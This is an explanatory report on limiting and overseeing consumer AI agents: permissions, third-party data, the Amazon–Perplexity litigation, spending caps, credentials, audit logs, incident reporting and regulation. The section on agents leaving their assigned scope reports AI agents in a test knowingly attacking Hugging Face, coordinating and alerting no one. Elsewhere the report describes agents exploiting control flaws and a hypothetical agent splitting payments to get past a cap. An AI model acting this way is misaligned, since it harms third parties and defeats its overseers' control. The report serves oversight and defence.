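The "always allow" button changes an arrangement more quickly than delegation does. Until the motorist clicks it, the agent works under bounded autonomy in the strict sense, at least for that kind of action. Afterwards it works in the loose sense, within a limit she set in a second while thinking about one request. She might click "always allow" when the agent asks to email an insurer about a quote. A week later, the same permission would let it email another insurer to cancel her policy. The permission covers both emails because the software treats them as the same kind of action, even though only the cancellation has a serious effect.

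A standing permission is much safer if it names the recipient and the purpose and has an end date. Without an end date, it can stay in force after the rules it was given under have changed. On 16 November, Apple introduced tighter controls in a test version of its Mac software, which separate access to the disability tools from broader control of the device. But IBTimes UK reports that permissions people had already granted would stay in force. If someone had given Muse wide access in September, Muse would therefore keep it unless that person changed the setting.

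### People who never agreed

The motorist can approve what an agent does with her own data, but her inbox also contains other people's data. An agent searching for last year's policy may come across a friend's email about getting divorced. The Legal 500 advises organisations to consider, before giving an agent access to an inbox, what data it needs, the lawful basis for using it and how they will inform the people affected. They may also need to formally assess the risks to those people's privacy.

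Data protection law in the UK and the EU exempts purely personal activities, so it doesn't apply to the motorist when she reads her own email. The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs her agent. That company can't treat the motorist's click as her friend's consent. It doesn't always need the friend's consent, though, because the law accepts other grounds for using the friend's data, including a legitimate interest that the friend's rights don't outweigh.

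If an agent needs one insurance document from a user's email, asking everyone who has written to her for approval would be impractical. With 300 correspondents, the agent would have to send 300 requests before it could start looking, and many people would never reply. It would be better to let the agent search only for messages from insurers and keep nothing else it comes across. None of the correspondence should be used to train future models.

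*ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, an article in The Insider, reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission got the social network X to stop training AI on other people's data collected by its agent, Grok Bot. The article gives the example of someone sending holiday photos to a friend who has connected the agent. The friend can let her agent look at the photos, but she can hardly give them to X on behalf of everyone in them.

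### Websites that refuse agents

A website's owner may also object to an agent that the user has approved. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, whose AI assistant can log into customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge thought that an agent might break the law if it kept entering accounts after a website had prohibited it, even with the user's permission.

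The main question in the appeal was whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers. One judge suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then went in, and said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reports. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the main federal computer-hacking law or its Californian counterpart, because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the ruling). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes it as the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

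The court relied partly on how the assistant works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. This reasoning may be less convincing for an agent that shops for days without hearing from its user. If so, frequent user approval would help a provider argue that the user, not the provider, was using the site.

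The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but the lawsuit continues. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026), that a judge had cut some claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

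Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse. From 20 September, people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the two companies were discussing an end to the block by 25 November.

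Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. If an agent is a separate business in this way, the shop can reasonably expect a say. Perplexity says internet users have a right to choose whatever AI they want. On that view, an agent is more like a browser, and the customer's approval should be enough.

Muse has features of both. It follows the customer's instructions, but Meta also signs agreements with retailers. The Paypers (2026) reports that companies including Marks & Spencer and easyJet have agreed to let Muse into their apps, and that Muse uses a company's website if the company offers no such connection. Meta therefore doesn't wait for a company's agreement before sending Muse to its website.

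Amazon also has money at stake, because advertising brings it $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of its annual revenue, and an agent can shop without seeing the adverts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents would need to offer a "fair exchange of value", Tyagi reports. Still, Amazon appears to follow its own principle in one respect. It says its feature for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

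The safest arrangement for the motorist is an agent that identifies itself as software and, if an insurer refuses agents, stops and gives her the link. If the cheapest insurers all refused agents to make comparison harder, she would get worse quotes or have to fill in the forms herself. But her approval of a £590 purchase can't count as the insurer's agreement to deal with software.

### When the approver should be an expert

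Some actions need approval from someone who understands them better than the user does. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, set out six principles for overseeing medical agents in *JAMA Health Forum* on 24 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, he responds to proposals to license these agents like doctors by saying that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit", and that it can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician can. He therefore wants independent checks of companies' claims about their agents, and careful choice of the conditions in which people use the agents.

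His example is an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication. A patient may reasonably trust it if her physician recommended it, but the same software may be riskier if anyone can use it without a doctor. He wants clinicians and their professional organisations to work with developers to define which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and how far patients may use it directly.

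A patient who taps "approve" on "Increase dose from 5 mg to 10 mg" has agreed to the change, but she probably can't tell whether the new dose is safe with her other medicines. Her doctor can judge that, but only the patient can say whether she would put up with swollen ankles for lower blood pressure. Each should approve the part they can judge. If the patient were asked to approve both, her approval would be valid but would give her very little protection.

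Experts' time is scarce, as critics of California's SB 903 complained, and a doctor could hardly review every dose change that a widely used agent proposed. Sharfstein's emphasis on conditions of use offers a partial answer. In this loose sense of bounded autonomy, a doctor could set the limits by deciding which patients are suitable and how much the agent may change the dose, then review only the exceptions.

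Professional judgement can also be necessary when no single action looks dangerous. Sharfstein says that talking to a counselling agent may go well in moderation but badly at more than 12 hours a day. Software can count the hours, but someone who knows the patient is better placed to judge whether that much use is a problem.

### When an update needs a fresh decision

An approval covers the agent as it was at the time of approval. The Legal 500 says an update can change the legal analysis if it gives an agent a new source of data, lets it take a new action or reduces human oversight, even if the product's overall purpose stays the same. For example, if an update lets an assistant that explains a household's spending also recommend loans, its provider may need authorisation for credit broking.

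A business that builds another company's agent into its own service may not control updates to that agent. The Legal 500 suggests that a retailer might be happy to let an agent check an order's status but want to assess a feature that requests refunds separately. The retailer's contract with the supplier could require notice, testing or approval before the supplier adds a new category of data, connects another company's service or removes a confirmation step. It should also settle who can suspend a feature and what happens to actions already in progress.

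Users need a similar protection. Suppose the motorist gives an agent permission to "manage my insurance" when it can only read policies and draft emails. If a January update lets it cancel policies, her old permission appears to cover that too. The provider should ask her again, because she could not have considered a power the agent didn't have.

Replacing the underlying model is a harder case, because the new model may make different mistakes even with the same tools, data and approval steps. Some providers change models every few months, so a full legal assessment each time would be slow and expensive. But a provider could rerun the same test renewals on each new model, and hold the update back if the new model declared the wrong mileage more often than the old one or asked about fewer of the cancellations.

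## Whether a limit on autonomy can be checked and enforced

The motorist's £700 limit can fail in several ways. The company that runs her agent may have no legal duty to respect it. The limit may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the agent can overlook. Or the agent may spend £900 and leave no record she could use to prove what went wrong. A limit can be sound in one of these respects and weak in another. For example, a bank's cap on agents' payments may block every payment above it even though no law requires the cap. A law may also require human review that nobody outside the company can verify.

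### Which limits the law requires

Only some of the documents that govern agents are law. A firm that ignores a regulator's guidance may be breaking the law it is based on, but a voluntary standard binds only firms that promise to follow it, usually in a contract.

| Instrument | Status | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU law, in force | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
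| Articles 22A to 22D | UK law, in force | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| UK consumer law | In force | £300,000 or 10% of turnover |
| FCA rules | Binding on authorised firms | No fixed limit |
| Illinois's therapy law | State law, in force | $10,000 per violation |
| DRCF, CMA, FCA and NCSC guidance on agents | Guidance | None for ignoring the guidance itself |
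| Singapore's framework and the FSB's proposed practices | Voluntary | None |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher is normally the maximum, although the AI Act uses the lower one for small firms.

These laws place general duties on organisations, such as keeping data secure, describing products honestly and letting people challenge certain automated decisions. None of them sets a spending cap or an expiry date for a consumer's agent, so the £700 limit binds the provider mainly through its contract with the motorist.

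A large maximum fine deters a firm only if the firm thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose the comparison site saves £400,000 a year by letting its reviewers click through automated refusals without reading them. If the fine would be £2 million but the regulator has only a 10% chance of catching the site each year, the expected cost is £200,000 a year, and the site saves money by breaking the law. Honest review would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were above 20%.

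Voluntary documents can gain some force over time. The work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on agents is not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what large buyers demand. A company that ignored a well-known NIST practice might also find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

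### Instructions and enforced permissions

A developer can write "never spend more than £700" in the agent's instructions, or have the payment service refuse any larger amount, whatever the model does.

Some models follow such instructions much more reliably than others. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports tests in which agents built on some models always withdrew when a signal marked a system as off-limits, while agents built on others withdrew 55% to 75% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But a provider can replace a model overnight, and a limit that depends on the model following instructions may then become more or less reliable.

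In October, NIST published ten principles for controlling agents' access in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and that NIST says "guardrails alone are insufficient".

The agent needs its own identity. If it logs in with the motorist's password, the insurer can't tell whether she or the agent declared the mileage. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an earlier post in the same series, warns that people now commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, tied to the person or system that operates it. This is easier inside a company, which can keep a register of its agents, than for an insurer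 dealing with strangers' agents. The FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of developing a way to tie an agent's credentials to its user's identity.

The agent also needs a credential with narrow permissions. Many developers give agents a long-lived key, a string of characters that works for anyone who holds it and may give access to everything in an account. A safer credential might let this agent buy one comprehensive policy, from any of five insurers, for up to £700, before Friday. The system can also require the agent to prove that it holds a second, secret key, so that a thief who copied the credential could not use it. If the agent passes work to another agent, it should pass on less authority than it has, since an agent that only collects quotes, for example, doesn't need permission to pay.

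The payment service should enforce the cap. Suppose two insurers request payments of £590 and £610 at the same moment. If the service compares each request with the £700 limit before it records either, it will approve both, and the motorist will spend £1,200. The service should set the money aside as soon as it approves the first request, so that the second fails.

How quickly revocation, which means cancelling a permission early, takes effect depends on how often the service checks the credential. Suppose an agent makes a faulty £20 payment every minute, and its owner cancels its permission at 10.05. If the service checks only whether the credential has reached its expiry time of 11.00, another 55 payments worth £1,100 may go through. If it checks for cancellation at every request, the payments stop almost at once. Checking every time makes each payment a little slower, and no payments can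 go through if the checking system fails, so some designers prefer credentials that expire after a few minutes.

Some problems have no agreed solution yet. In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined. A burglar with both the motorist's address and her holiday dates would know when her house is empty, though either piece of information is fairly harmless alone.

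### When agents leave their assigned scope

The NCSC warned that a capable agent may also find flaws in enforced permissions. In July 2026, during a test, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Gleb Tsipursky, citing an outside investigation in an opinion piece for Common Dreams, writes that no person had approved the attack or directed its steps, and that the agents had recognised it was outside their assigned scope. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to National Law Review, none of them alerted a researcher, and the developer did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

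The incident shows that a capable agent can recognise a limit and still exceed it. It doesn't show how often an ordinary shopping agent would break its limits, because these agents were skilled at hacking and were being tested on it. OpenAI learned of the attack through the efforts of a victim, which is worrying because many smaller organisations would have been much less likely to notice.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI. The advice is mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents do long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to deployers.

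The agencies advise companies to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the companies' controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Companies should keep monitoring systems and logs out of the agents' reach, and be able to stop an agent quickly and cancel any credentials it has obtained. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the improved controls would have caught it, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. They should also have people verify the important facts, and cross-check those facts with models from a different family than the one that caused the incident. These checks go further than Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, which run on the same company's technology as the agents they check.

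### What an approval record can prove

If the motorist's agent buys the wrong policy, she may need to convince an insurer, a bank or a court of what happened. An entry that says "purchase approved, 9.14 p.m." would help her very little. A useful record would answer more specific questions:

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Its identifier, its model version and the company responsible for it |
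| What could it do? | The permissions and limits in force at that moment |
| What did she accept? | The exact screen she saw, linked to one exact request |
| Who accepted it? | Proof tied to her, such as a signature from a key on her phone |
| What happened next? | The request that the system sent and the insurer's receipt |
| What did the controls stop? | Refused and failed requests as well as successful ones |

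Refused requests matter because they may show that the agent tried three times to spend £900 before it found a way to pay in two parts. The permissions also matter, since she may have changed them afterwards.

She also has to trust that nobody has edited the record. A developer can make changes visible by giving each entry a short code that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

code *n* = *H*(code *n* − 1, entry *n*)

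Here *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably with any change to its input. If the provider later altered the mileage in entry 40, the code for that entry and every code after it would no longer match. But a provider that held the whole record could recalculate all the codes, so it would need to send the latest code regularly to someone else, such as the motorist or a timestamping service. The codes still can't show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it, or that the provider recorded everything. The motorist would still want to compare the record with the insurer's and the bank's.

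Even an unaltered approval record may show only that someone clicked. NIST compares careless approvals of agents' actions to a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop. That tap leaves the same record as a genuine approval. NIST concludes that reflexive approval undermines the accountability the approval step was supposed to provide.

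If an insurer's employee approves an agent's proposals very quickly, she may not be reading the files, but timestamps don't show whether she had the authority to disagree. An outsider would learn more from how many proposals she changed, what evidence she opened, and how many errors planted to test her she caught.

Enforcement depends heavily on who has to prove whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by solely automated decisions. Uber said its employees had been involved, but it had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic. The drivers would probably have lost if they had been required to prove that the employees did nothing useful, because Uber had all the records. California's No Robo Bosses Act similarly puts the burden of proof on the employer.

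The motorist can ask the provider for her personal data, which it must normally supply within a month. But it may withhold parts that would reveal other people's data or its trade secrets, and it may have deleted the record by the time she discovers a wrong mileage. The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but her agent probably isn't high-risk. Even if it were, six months might be too short, because she might make a claim in the tenth month of her policy. Keeping a full log for years would also create a privacy problem, because it would include everything her agent read, such as her friend's email about the divorce.

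### Measuring whether an agent stops when it should

Under the loose sense of bounded autonomy, an outsider would also want to know whether an agent hands the right cases to a person. Sarkar tries to measure this with RegLLM, a test for agents that answer questions about financial regulation. The agent can search parts of the FCA's rulebook, cite a provision, answer the question or escalate it to a qualified person. The test includes questions that the agent should escalate, such as a demand for a guarantee or a request to predict what a regulator will do.

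RegLLM records six signals:

- whether the provisions that the agent cites exist
- whether its answer draws on them
- whether the answer follows the required format
- whether the agent escalated when it should have
- how well the answer fits 16 principles based on the FCA's rules
- how often an unsafe action gets through

A program can check the citations and the format exactly, and compare the answer's wording with its sources. Escalation is harder to check, because someone must first label each question as one the agent should answer or one it should hand over. Sarkar generated these labels from templates, without a compliance expert, so the test measures how closely an agent's decisions match the templates. A score for the principles depends on the judgement of another AI model or a simpler program like the one Sarkar used.

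The signals can also train an agent. RegLLM gives each attempt a reward,

*R* = *w*<sub>v</sub> × *R*<sub>v</sub> + *w*<sub>c</sub> × *R*<sub>c</sub> − *λ* × (broken rule),

where *R*<sub>v</sub> is the average score for citations, sources, format and escalation, *R*<sub>c</sub> is the score for the principles, and the weights *w*<sub>v</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> set how much each counts. The last bracket equals 1 if the agent broke a fixed rule and 0 if it didn't. An agent that answers well but should have escalated therefore loses points.

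In the first run, a very simple program answered 12 questions with and without a supervisor, which is separate software that blocks any answer without a citation and escalates the question instead. The supervisor cut unsafe actions from four (33%) to one (8%) and raised the share of necessary escalations that took place from zero to 67%. That was probably two out of three, since about a quarter of the questions needed escalation.

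Sarkar then ran two pilots on a small language model, with the same eight questions and nominally the same settings. Before any extra training, the model made all the necessary escalations in one pilot and half of them in the other. Only about two of the eight questions required escalation, so the difference was probably a single question. Training the model to give better answers seemed to make it escalate less in one pilot and more in the other.

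Sarkar treats this variation as the main finding and warns that pilots of this size can't separate the effect of training from chance and differences between computers. The warning is justified, because an agent that escalates two questions out of two could have a true escalation rate anywhere from 16% to 100%, with 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 96 questions that need escalation, or nearly 400 in total if the share needing escalation were the same as Sarkar's.

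The supervisor never stepped in during the pilots. The model cited a provision in every answer, so it always passed the citation check, even though it missed a necessary escalation in one pilot. Similarly, a check that the motorist's form contains a mileage would accept 8,000 even if that figure were wrong.

### Standards still in progress

NIST's identity project has produced ten tenets but not yet a detailed guide. More than 600 responses to its February paper helped shape the tenets, and NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples, Biometric Update reports.

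International standards bodies have gone further on some points. In 2024, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Their guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a draft in 2025. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that an auditor examined the organisation's procedures, but the motorist could not learn from it whether her £700 limit works.

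The European standards for the AI Act will have more legal effect. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the European Commission has published for this purpose, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed their original target of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures to finish by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Until the standards are ready, each provider must decide for itself what Article 14's general aims require.

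### Incidents and near-misses

Regulators can learn from failures only if they hear about them. The three US agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. National Law Review lists unauthorised financial transactions among the agencies' examples.

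The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If the motorist's agent exceeded her cap to finish the task, that could count as a control incident, but it wouldn't if the agent had paid because of instructions on a malicious web page. The provider could tell which had happened only if the log included the pages the agent had read.

Near-misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose the comparison site's agent leaves one driver in 10,000 uninsured, and in one renewal out of 200 it tries to cancel a policy too early but a date check stops it. After 1,000 renewals, the site will have seen about five near-misses and probably no uninsured drivers, so it would have a chance to fix the agent before a driver is left uninsured.

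The agencies ask companies to notify the victims of an incident and, after making any reports the law requires, to voluntarily tell the government about incidents and near-misses. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this approach leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Tsipursky wants Congress to require companies to report serious incidents within a set time, with enough evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct what the agent did and was permitted to do. He would also base the required controls on an agent's powers, such as whether it can spend money or run code, because regulators can observe those powers more easily than intelligence.

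Some reporting duties already exist. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Neither law covers a near-miss in which the controls worked. According to The Paypers, the FCA said in October that financial firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses.

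Companies may be reluctant to report near-misses that could later help someone sue them, and a firm that looks hard for problems will appear worse than one that doesn't. American aviation addresses part of this problem by having NASA, which is not the regulator, collect pilots' confidential reports. The regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported promptly. A similar scheme for agents would need a clear threshold for reporting, because an agent may harmlessly hit a limit hundreds of times a day.

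NIST is also revising its general guidance on responding to incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop that NIST held in May with more than 400 participants. The revised guidance may have one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

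### The ICO's enquiries and penalties so far

After the summer's incidents, the ICO contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about their testing and use of agents, to establish what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place at the time. In October it said these enquiries were continuing, and it announced no penalty.

On 8 October the ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) lists its six themes as security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and the lawful use of data. The questions covered tamper-evident logs and agent identifiers, according to Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026). According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to make a "deliberate"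 choice about how much autonomy to give an agent, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. It suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions.

The responses will inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An organisation doesn't break the law merely by departing from a statutory code, but courts and the ICO must take the code into account where relevant, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance. If the code specified what a record of human review should contain, a company whose only record was a list of clicks would find it harder to defend itself.

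No regulator appears to have fined an organisation yet for failing to oversee an AI agent, but regulators have penalised similar failures in older systems. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it gave riders no proper way to have a person review an algorithm's decisions about them. Data protection cases can take years to resolve. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million over children's privacy in 2023, and TikTok agreed to pay only in September 2026, when it withdrew its appeal.
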